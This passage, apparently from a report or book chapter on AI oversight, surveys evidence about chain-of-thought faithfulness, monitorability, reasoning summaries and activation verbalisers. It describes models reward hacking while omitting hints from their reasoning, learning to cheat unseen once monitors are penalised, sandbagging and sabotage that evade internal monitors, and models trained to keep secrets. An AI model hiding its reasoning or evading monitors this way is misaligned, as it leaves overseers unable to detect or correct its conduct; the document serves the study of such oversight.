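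The interviewer's instructions can also change the answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when system prompts asked it to assert claims it knew were false, if it judged that the claims would cause little harm. It might also see little harm in a false rating of its own circumstances. An interviewer could test for this by varying the system prompt and the tone of the questions, and by giving the model reasons to favor a positive answer in some runs and a negative one in others. If the rating follows the reasons, it reflects the interview more than the model. A model may also answer differently when it suspects it is being tested, and Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model.

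Developers can also interview a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. Comparing its answers with the final model's would help show whether later training changed them. If an early checkpoint rated its circumstances at 3 and the final model rated them at 5 when asked the same questions, later training probably caused the difference. The comparison would not show which rating was more accurate, because earlier training had shaped the checkpoint's rating too.

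A checkpoint's opinion also comes from weights that the public may never use. This matters if a developer asks a checkpoint whether it accepts some part of its planned training and then reports the answer under the released model's name. The published reviews show how easily versions get confused. Mythos Preview, reviewing the Opus 4.8 chapter, asked for confirmation that one of the chapter's claims came from a check of the shipped checkpoint, and Mythos 5 found inconsistent references to model snapshots in the Opus 5 draft. Developers can address this in interviews by printing the checkpoint's identity next to its answers and asking the released model the same questions several times.

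## Written reasoning, and whether it reports what produced the answer

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, seems more direct than an interview, in which the model describes its conduct afterward in reply to someone else's question. Overseers who can read the raw text know which weights generated every sentence, but not whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

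A model's written reasoning may not report what produced its answer. A written step can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input, but the model also does a large amount of computation for every token, and most of it never appears as text. A person who adds 17 and 25 mentally and is then asked to show their working may write down a method they did not use. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers without paper, so in that case the working shows most of what they did. A chain of thought can likewise record steps the model relied on or describe a method it did not use.

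### The hint experiments

Researchers can test faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced an output, by introducing a possible cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, describes the best-known version of this test. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different option. They counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint when the answer switched to the hinted option. For example, if 40 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. The hint was the likely cause of the switches because nothing else had changed, and the researchers corrected for answers that would have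 switched by chance.

There were six kinds of hint. In the first three, a user or professor suggested an answer, an earlier turn in the model's own voice contained one, or a small square marked the chosen option in a series of worked examples and then in the real question. The other three looked more like cheating. The answer appeared in the question's metadata, in leaked grading code, or in a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

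Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, than on the easier exam questions of MMLU. The relative drop was 44 per cent for Claude and 32 per cent for R1, which is a concern for overseers who want to use models on hard problems.

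The researchers expected that a model trained to rely more on its reasoning would also disclose more. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. The disclosure rate rose at first, by 63 per cent in relative terms on one test and 41 per cent on the other, but levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on GPQA.

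Another experiment rewarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. This is a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most test settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

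Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many components, so any linear narrative has to leave out most of it. They report that many chains of thought that fail the hint test, more than half in some models, count as faithful on other measures. They also report that models mention hints much more often when given a larger inference budget.

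The objection works well for a chain of thought that omits one influence among several, but less well for the reward-hacking result, where the model wrote a different reason for an answer that the hint had determined. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions either, since Anthropic found that unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than faithful ones. Harder questions may account for some of that difference, because they tend to require longer reasoning and also had lower disclosure rates.

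These results cover 2025 models. In later system cards, the company wrote that its newer models had largely stopped using such hints, which would leave the test with little to measure. Reruns on thirty models contradict this, since every Claude model tested still follows some hints, though the newer ones do so less often. All thirty models disclose a hint they followed more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The newest GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention them, but outsiders see only summaries of their reasoning, and a summariser may have removed some mentions.

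The reruns did not reproduce the published figures for R1. Part of the reason may be the judge, a second model that decides whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint but does not produce any of the reasoning. On the same R1 transcripts, Claude 3 Opus found much less disclosure than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and nobody has ground-truth labels to settle which was right. The percentages are therefore more reliable for comparing models scored by the same judge than as absolute rates.

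Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had used contrived hints, multiple-choice quizzes and models from only two developers. They also noted that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, a limitation that turned out to be very important.

### When the model needs the written steps

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish two roles of reasoning text. The text is a rationalisation if the model scores about as well when it answers immediately, and a computation if the model scores clearly better with the text. For the second role, they tested whether models could disguise their reasoning from a monitor, which is a model that reads another model's reasoning or actions for signs of some property.

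METR replicated an earlier experiment with other models. From 546 hard science questions, it kept the 152 on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50 per cent better with a chain of thought. It then instructed three models to solve the problems while disguising their reasoning as something else. The models could not evade even monitors weaker than themselves without losing a lot of accuracy. As a monitor, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, achieved an average AUROC of 0.82, meaning it gave a disguised chain of thought a higher suspicion score than an ordinary one about 82 per cent of the time. The more capable o3 reached 0.94.

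These chains of thought were step-by-step text in an ordinary reply, whereas the hint experiment also covered the separate text that models produce in a reasoning mode. When METR switched that mode on, monitors caught nearly every attempt because the models began by writing out their plan. METR warns that models with subtler goals, or models trained against a monitor, may not write out their plans this way.

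METR also ran a study closer to the hint experiments, giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) presents this as a different question from Anthropic's. METR wanted to know whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice, even if it omits some factors behind a decision.

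Both sets of results can be true of the same model. A hint that reads "the answer is C" requires no working, so it can change the model's answer without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. If the clue is a formula that takes twelve steps to evaluate, the model has to keep track of intermediate results, and once a calculation is long enough, it can only do that by writing them down. Anthropic's low percentages come mostly from hints that require no working, and METR's high percentages come mostly from clues that require long calculations.

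Evidence from a real training run fits this explanation. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor one of OpenAI's most advanced models as it trained on coding tasks in 2025. The model had found two widespread ways to pass a task's tests without doing the work. The monitor caught 60 per cent of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95 per cent when it also saw the chain of thought, where the model often stated its plan outright. Unlike cheating on a multiple-choice question, which only requires picking a letter, cheating on a coding task usually involves finding a weakness and working out how to use it.

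The protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that amount is growing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure it for OpenAI's current flagship. The post puts Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that Astra completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. It calls the estimate rough because the benchmark has too few long tasks. If the estimate is approximately right, much of the work that once required written reasoning no longer does, and the 2025 results offer no assurance about that work.

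### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Baker and colleagues conclude that overseers should care more about monitorability than about faithfulness in itself. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour. A complete account of the computation would have to include all the activations, and nobody knows the true reasoning process well enough to check a shorter account. A person can, however, check whether an agent tampered with a test. Baker and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful with respect to a property if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. Monitoring can then fail either because the information is missing or because it is in a form the monitor can't interpret, as when the reasoning is in French and the monitor can process only English.

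Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, turned this into a score called g-mean². It multiplies a true positive rate, the share of real cases that the monitor flags, by a true negative rate, the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out the version for experiments with a planted cue:

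g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR without the cue × TNR with the cue)

The true positive rate needs an adjustment because the model would sometimes have given the cued answer without the cue, and no single response shows when this is the case. If a model gives the cued answer in 50 per cent of runs with the cue and 10 per cent without it, the cue accounts for at least 40 of every 50 cued answers, or 80 per cent. A monitor that flags 80 per cent or more of the cued answers therefore gets a score of 1, and one that flags 64 per cent gets 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. The true negative rate has two parts, one for runs without the cue and one for runs where the model saw the cue but answered differently. If both are 0.9, their geometric mean is 0.9, and the second monitor's final score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

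Because the two rates are multiplied, a monitor can't do well by flagging everything. It would have a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it would score 0, whereas an average would give it 0.5. The drawback of the adjustment is that the score depends on how many cued answers the monitor flags but not on whether it picked the right ones, so a monitor that flagged 80 per cent of them at random would also get full marks for true positives.

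Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa, and they give an example in each direction.

In the first, DeepSeek-14B, a model with public weights, looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with the written step of identifying a vulnerability. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which suggests that the written step is connected to something that affects the answer. The researchers then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and had it grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grade in 42 per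 cent of cases, while always choosing the most common grade would have matched in 53 per cent. In one analysis, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The jury accepted this, although the overflow can't happen that way because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

In the second case, the researchers gave the same model a hint that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into those where the answer had changed and those where it hadn't, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because every changed answer matched the hint. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73 per cent of a selected set of cases. Seven attempts to find a compact site inside the model that carried the expert's influence all failed, so the researchers could not check whether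 those mentions described how the influence worked.

The first case is weaker because the difference in changed verdicts is only borderline significant (p = 0.051), and grading a security analysis tests the jury's expertise more than its ability to spot a hidden influence. Li and colleagues also expect newer models to be better monitors. The second case is more troubling for anyone who takes a high detection rate as evidence that the chain of thought is informative, since the monitor could have scored 22 out of 22 without reading it. Li and colleagues propose that researchers state, for every claim, which property they tested, which text they examined, and which links between model, reasoning, answer and monitor they tested or assumed.

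### What training does to reasoning text

If a chain of thought reveals cheating, a developer may be tempted to penalise the reasoning. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on coding tasks where it could edit the tests but was told not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they undid the model's edits. With ordinary rewards, the model cheated more and more and wrote openly about it, so a monitor that read only the reasoning eventually caught almost every case.

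The researchers then changed the reward so that the model also had to avoid triggering the monitor. The model produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. The model's reasoning now read like ordinary work on the problem, and it edited the tests without explanation.

This happens because the penalty applies to the text. A model can avoid it by giving up the plan to cheat or by no longer writing the plan down, and both earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever is easier to learn. The cheats in this experiment were simple enough to carry out without written planning, so the model could keep cheating without writing about it. The text had been useful because nothing in training depended on how it looked. Once the penalty was added, a clean chain of thought showed mainly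 that the model had learned what the monitor accepts. The penalty was purely beneficial early in training, and the researchers could see when that ended only because they had an independent measure of cheating, which developers often lack.

Gentler pressures could have a similar effect. Baker and colleagues list several, including ratings from users who have seen the reasoning behind a response, and even fixing only the training-task flaws that the monitor reports. They also list length penalties, which developers use because long reasoning is slow and expensive.

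Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested length pressure on three small models with public weights, using three training methods that shorten reasoning in different ways. They measured faithfulness indirectly, by having a second model predict how the first would answer a related question, with and without seeing the first model's chain of thought on the original question. The score is the gain in prediction accuracy from seeing the chain of thought, as a share of the largest gain possible. For Qwen3-8B before this training, the chain of thought raised prediction accuracy from 68.30 to 77.76 per cent, so the score was (77.76 − 68.30) / (100 − 68.30), or about 30 per cent.

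After models were trained for brevity, the faithfulness score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent rather than because the text had lost information. Before training, for example, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in about 1 per cent of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with one of the methods, it gave that diagnosis in 91 per cent of samples for diabetic-range patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent because the answers no longer reliably followed the stated reason.

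Monitorability declined less. When the cue was a user's political or personal preference, no trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70 per cent shorter. Misleading cues in medical questions became hard to detect only under the strictest length target, where Qwen3-4B's score dropped from 0.87 to 0.62. In some of those failures the model left the cue out of its reasoning, and in others it mentioned the cue as agreeing with a conclusion it had supposedly reached on clinical grounds.

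Length pressure therefore seems much less damaging than a penalty on what the reasoning contains, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The researchers could not test long agentic tasks because models of that size can't complete them reliably. The study also shows that whether training "harmed faithfulness" depends on how faithfulness is defined. Under the study's definition, a model can become less faithful because its answers become erratic, even if its reasoning stays the same.

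### Control over the reasoning text, and GPT-6 Astra

A penalty changes what a model writes by default. Developers use the term "controllability" for a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's CoT-Control Study* describes a test suite from March 2026 that pairs more than 13,000 benchmark tasks with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as writing only in lowercase. Models at the time were bad at following these instructions. This was good for oversight, because a model that cannot change the style of its reasoning on request probably cannot censor it well either.

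GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The news site Forkast gives controllability figures of 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release in September, confirms that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors.

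OpenAI adds that it has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That matches the results of Emmons and METR, though a model that can do more without writing can do more of these tasks. The company also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that asked for it. However, monitorability also fell outside instructed evasion. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage of the system card that describes a decrease on the standard evaluations, with results both for tests that encourage evasion and for tests that don't. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

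Lower monitorability also affects other measurements in the same document. According to a change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised a section on metagaming, a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, to emphasise that it measures only the metagaming that the model writes in its chain of thought. If a new model writes less of what it computes, its count could fall while the behaviour stays the same. The same caution applies to the speculation about graders that worried Anthropic's staff in Opus 4.8. They could see it increasing because the model wrote it down, and a later decrease could mean that the model was speculating less or only that it was writing less of its speculation down.

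### What the source test leaves open

A raw chain of thought fully passes the source test, so admissions in it are valuable evidence. If the model writes a plan to skip the tests and then skips them, the plan and the action support each other. The absence of an admission is weaker evidence, especially if the model could have acted the same way without written reasoning.

Knowing who wrote the reasoning doesn't show that the stated reasons affected the answer. A tester can check by changing the text. Li and colleagues suggest cutting the reasoning short, or editing one step and letting the model continue from there. This resembles the swap test, but changes a passage instead of a component. Suppose a reviewer model's reasoning objects to a small sample and the model then judges a safety assessment inadequate. If the verdict stays the same in 19 of 20 runs without the objection, the objection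 probably wasn't needed. It might still have contributed, since a model with two sufficient reasons will reach the same verdict after losing either one. The endorsement test is little help, because a model's confirmation that the objection decided the matter is another explanation that needs the same checks as the first.

Training can also influence what the reasoning contains before the model writes anything. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the monitor's scores determined which plans appeared in the reasoning, as a strict critic might, but by changing the model's weights. A log of the trained model's work would show the model as the only author. To judge how far to trust the text, an overseer therefore also needs the developer's account of whether any reward or penalty depended on what the reasoning contained.

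## Reasoning summaries written by a second model

Researchers designed most faithfulness and monitoring experiments for raw chains of thought, but people outside the developer can't get these from most current commercial models. They receive an answer and, usually only on request, a second model's summary of the reasoning.

### What a customer receives

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude writes its reasoning before its answer, and a different model from the one the customer selected summarises that reasoning as it arrives. The customer can read the summary, but the reasoning model never receives it. No display setting returns the raw text, though Anthropic still charges for every token of the full reasoning.

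The full reasoning reaches the customer's computer only in encrypted form. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, an encrypted copy that the customer's software sends back with later messages. Anthropic decrypts it so that Claude can continue from the full text, but the customer has only the summary. If Claude wrote down three doubts about a safety report and the summary included only one, Claude's next answer may rest on doubts that the customer has never seen.

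Claude models from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 onwards return no reasoning summary by default. The block contains only its signature unless the customer asks for readable text. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Several recent models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. Even these reach the customer only as summaries, although the model gets the full updates back on the next turn.

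OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements for customers who build on their models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by default | No on recent models; yes on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | No | No |
| Documented author of the summary | A different model | A "summarizer" with settings such as concise and detailed | Apparently the thinking model itself |
| Basis of the charge | Full reasoning | Full reasoning | Full reasoning |
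| Form of the full reasoning between requests | Encrypted signature | Encrypted reasoning item | Encrypted thought signature |

A customer who asks for a summary may not get one. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the summary may be empty, for example if the model did too little reasoning, though the encrypted signature is always there. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained of missing summaries from o3, a 2025 reasoning model. A reply on OpenAI's behalf called this "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools.

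Newer models have had the same problem. The Stack quotes a passage of the GPT-6 Astra system card about tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. At that rate, if the model writes down a plan in only one step, there is a 20 per cent chance that the step has a summary. If it mentions the plan in three steps, the chance that at least one of them has a summary is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Both figures assume that the gaps fall at random, and the summary would still have to include the plan. Overseers most need the summaries on long runs with tools, where an agent can do the most damage.

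### Why developers withhold the raw text

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, with a model-written summary in place of the raw chain of thought. In its announcement, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning as grounds for this choice. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or please users, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training.

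Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning to customers. Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models later that year and told customers to contact its sales team if, "in rare cases", they needed the full text.

The companies' current explanations are brief. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". OpenAI gives more specific guidance for gpt-oss, a family of models with public weights, because anyone who runs them can read the raw chain of thought. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the chain of thought is meant for analysis and safety research. It tells developers not to show it to end users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal instructions the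 developer wanted to keep private.

Another reason is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Reasoning text is valuable for this because it contains worked steps as well as answers. OpenAI deletes encrypted reasoning from a conversation when a customer switches to another model family or a less capable model, and calls this a safeguard against distillation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying it strengthened its protections again for its latest models. Several Claude models may also refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer, under a category Anthropic calls "reasoning extraction".

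These are reasonable grounds for not publishing raw reasoning, but weaker grounds for withholding it from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. They don't apply to aggregate figures. A developer could report how often its summaries omit doubts the model stated in its reasoning, without releasing any traces.

The argument about pressure is the most relevant to oversight. If users can read the reasoning, their ratings could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of it, which would be a milder form of the penalty that Baker and colleagues tested. Hiding the raw text removes that source of pressure, so a developer can make the summary presentable and leave the reasoning alone. But the summary is then a poor substitute for the reasoning as evidence, because it may omit what an overseer is looking for. Outsiders also have to trust that the developer has left the reasoning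 alone.

Critics of hidden reasoning object that outsiders lose evidence they used to have. When Anthropic published its hint experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, any customer could rerun it and read the same kind of text Anthropic's researchers had. A customer who repeats it on a current Claude model tests the model and its summariser together.

### How a mention of a hint can disappear

Suppose a chemistry question has four options and its metadata hints that the answer is C. In its raw reasoning, the model calculates that the answer is B, notes that the metadata lists C, raises the possibility that it misread the units and switches to C. The summariser writes, "I worked through the calculation, checked the units and concluded that the answer is C."

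This invented summary is fluent and about the right length, but it omits the hint and the original answer. It also replaces a doubt about the units with a completed check that the model never reported. Li and colleagues describe both omissions and additions as risks of summarising. A summary may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge confidence, and it may add unsupported claims or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

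Over many questions, the omissions would distort the measured disclosure rate. Let r be the share of raw traces that mention the hint and k the share of those mentions that the summaries keep. If the summariser never adds a mention of its own, the rate that an outsider measures is

m = r × k

If m is 20 per cent, the model may have disclosed the hint in 20 per cent of its traces, with the summariser keeping every mention, or in all of them, with the summariser keeping one mention in five. An outsider knows only m, and so can conclude only that r is at least m.

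Summarisers can also distort comparisons between models. A model with r = 40 per cent scores 20 per cent if its summariser keeps half of the mentions (k = 50 per cent), while a model with r = 25 per cent scores 25 per cent if its summariser keeps them all. The second model would look more open although it disclosed less.

A mention of the hint in the summary is fairly good evidence that the raw reasoning mentioned it too. The main exception would be a summariser that also reads the question and picks up the hint from there. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the outsider learns very little about whether the raw reasoning did.

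Claude's summaries fail the source test because, by Anthropic's own description, a different model chose the words. Summaries often use the first person, so a reader could easily take the words for the reasoning model's own. In an OpenAI example, the summary for a question about the capital of France begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". Google's case is less clear, since its documentation describes thinking models as generating full thoughts and then outputting summaries, which could mean that one model does both.

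The swap test needs a small change here. The summariser can't affect Claude's answer, because Claude never reads the summary, but it can affect how an overseer judges that answer. A tester would give the same monitor the raw reasoning in one condition and the summary in the other, and count how often its verdict changes. Customers can't run this test on Claude, and rerunning the question with a different summary setting isn't a clean substitute, because the model writes new reasoning each time.

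In normal use, the model can't endorse the summary because it never sees it. A customer could paste the summary into a later message and ask whether it omits any important doubt. If the model's earlier reasoning is still in its context, it can compare the summary with that reasoning. However, a truthful answer such as "yes, I also considered the metadata" would disclose part of the hidden reasoning, so the safeguard against reasoning extraction might block it. The developer could run the same check without that obstacle and verify the model's answer against the raw reasoning.

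### What comparisons have found

Outsiders have had little evidence for judging how well summaries preserve a model's reasoning. Anthropic says that summarisation preserves the key ideas of Claude's thinking but gives no measurement to support this. The claim also depends on what counts as a key idea. In a solution to a mathematics problem, the key ideas are the steps that led to the answer, but the most important sentence for an overseer may be an aside that was not part of the solution.

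*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares hidden reasoning obtained from commercial models with the summaries that customers receive. On competitive programming problems, the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary. That ratio alone doesn't show how much of the reasoning's content the summary preserves, because long reasoning often repeats itself and a good summary of it can be short.

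The researchers then looked at content, using problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. To make sure they had nearly all of the text, they kept only traces whose length was within 5 per cent of the length the provider reported. This left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, one per problem. A language model and a coding agent flagged potentially interesting cases, and the researchers inspected every pair of reasoning and summary by hand.

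In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. An overseer would want to know this because it suggests that the answer may not have come from the derivation. The summary also gave the answer first in 8 of those 9 cases, so the summariser usually preserved this evidence. One other summary covered only the end of the reasoning, where the model was dealing with the format of its answer. It contained no mathematics, so a reader would have learned nothing about how the model solved the problem.

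The sample is too small to support a general rate. With 8 of 9 cases preserved, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 52 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Estimating a share near 90 per cent to within 5 points would take roughly 140 cases. Answers are also easy for a summariser to keep because they are short and obviously important. The result may not apply to passing remarks about a hint or a grader, which are neither.

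*SELFDOUBT* (2026) offers indirect evidence about hedging. It estimates how likely an answer is to be right from the balance between hedging and verification in the reasoning text. The study covers seven models on multiple-choice questions, four of which run locally and give full traces. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, give only summaries, which make uncertainty harder to estimate, according to the study.

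Some of the link between hedging and wrong answers survives in the summaries, though. For Sonnet 4.6, 425 of 797 summaries had no hedging, and 98.1 per cent of the answers in that group were correct. If the summariser deleted hedges at random, that group should contain more wrong answers, unless Sonnet 4.6 rarely made mistakes on these questions anyway. But the study compares full traces from some models with summaries from others, so it can't show how much hedging any one summariser removed.

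No published study seems to have measured how often commercial reasoning summaries keep a hesitation or a mention of a hint. Li and colleagues warn that summaries can lose these details, but they tested only internal activations and raw reasoning and left the effect of summarising to future work. Researchers could summarise the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, or another model with public weights, using a model of their choice and count what the summaries leave out. That would show what summarisers tend to drop, but the ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use may have different instructions.

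The summariser can also change between models and over time. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the thinking output are more detailed than the rest, whereas Mythos Preview's summariser compresses from the first word. A mention of a hint near the start of the reasoning might therefore appear in the output of Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview, even if both models wrote the same sentence. When Anthropic introduced summaries, it warned that their behaviour could change as it improved the feature. If disclosure falls from one Claude release to the next, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the summariser caused it.

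### Who can read the raw reasoning

Developers have the best access to a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes universal monitoring of full trajectories, including chains of thought, when the company develops and deploys Astra and similar models internally. OpenAI can therefore report how often a pattern appears in the raw text, and it could measure how much of that text its summaries preserve. Outsiders can't check such figures unless the company shows them the data.

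Some outside evaluators also get raw reasoning. The Stack reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and found its raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". A customer could hardly have discovered this from the summaries, because a summariser can turn clipped notes into clear prose, even if the reasoning becomes steadily harder to read.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business press, reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. Evaluators can't read thousands of long traces by hand, so although AISI had the raw text, it had to rely on OpenAI's models for much of the reading. The choice of monitor matters a great deal because models from the same family may share blind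 spots.

The same article describes a result that complicates the case for raw access. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The monitor may have accepted the reasoning's justifications for actions that looked suspicious by themselves. Baker and colleagues found the opposite with an earlier pair of models, where the monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning.

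Such a monitor might perform better or worse with a summary than with the raw text. The summary could leave out a long and persuasive excuse, or it could keep the excuse and drop the sentence that exposes it. AISI could test this by adding a third condition, in which the monitor sees the actions and the summary for the same set of records.

These differences in access limit what each party can claim. A customer can report that a summary mentioned a hint, but not that the model failed to mention one. An evaluator with raw traces can make both claims about the runs it examined, if it says which model read them. Someone who runs gpt-oss can also make both claims, but only about that model, and others can repeat the work. The developer can make them about its commercial models at full scale. To have its preservation figures checked, it could let an evaluator draw a random sample of traces and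 summaries under a confidentiality agreement.

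## Activation verbalisers, and whether a model explains itself better than another can

Someone who reads all of a model's raw reasoning may still miss a plan or a suspicion that the model never wrote down. Researchers with access to the weights can look for it in the activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, each token produces a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers. Nobody can read these numbers directly. An activation verbaliser is a second model that takes some of them as input and describes them in words.

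An auditor with the developer's permission can compare a summary of a model's reasoning with the original. An activation has no original wording, so researchers have to check a verbaliser's description of it indirectly.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) turned verbalising into question answering. Their training data consists of conversations in which the assistant follows a known instruction, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers run part of a conversation through the model under study and copy its activations from one layer. They insert these activations into the input of a second model, the verbaliser, add a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and train the verbaliser to give the known answer. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model wrote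 both the instructions and the question-answer pairs, so the verbaliser partly learns another model's idea of a good answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on more varied data, hoping they would answer questions unlike any in training. They kept the LatentQA conversations and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task in which the verbaliser receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the words just before or after them. Any text can supply examples for this task. The full training set had about a million examples.

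The prompt to an Activation Oracle contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. At an early layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to that length, so only v's direction matters and an unusually large activation can't outweigh the rest of the prompt.

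To test the oracles, the researchers used models with planted secrets. In one set, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers gave the oracle activations from a conversation that didn't contain the word and asked it what the word was. It was right only 21 per cent of the time, but the best earlier method that used the model's internals was right 4 per cent of the time. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. These results are a real achievement, because the oracle had never trained on activations from models with secrets. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, it did worse than a method that needed no access to the internals and had the model complete a sentence like "The secret is...".

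An overseer who doesn't already know the secret can't easily tell correct answers from wrong ones. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is often wrong and isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it usually answers even when it has little evidence.

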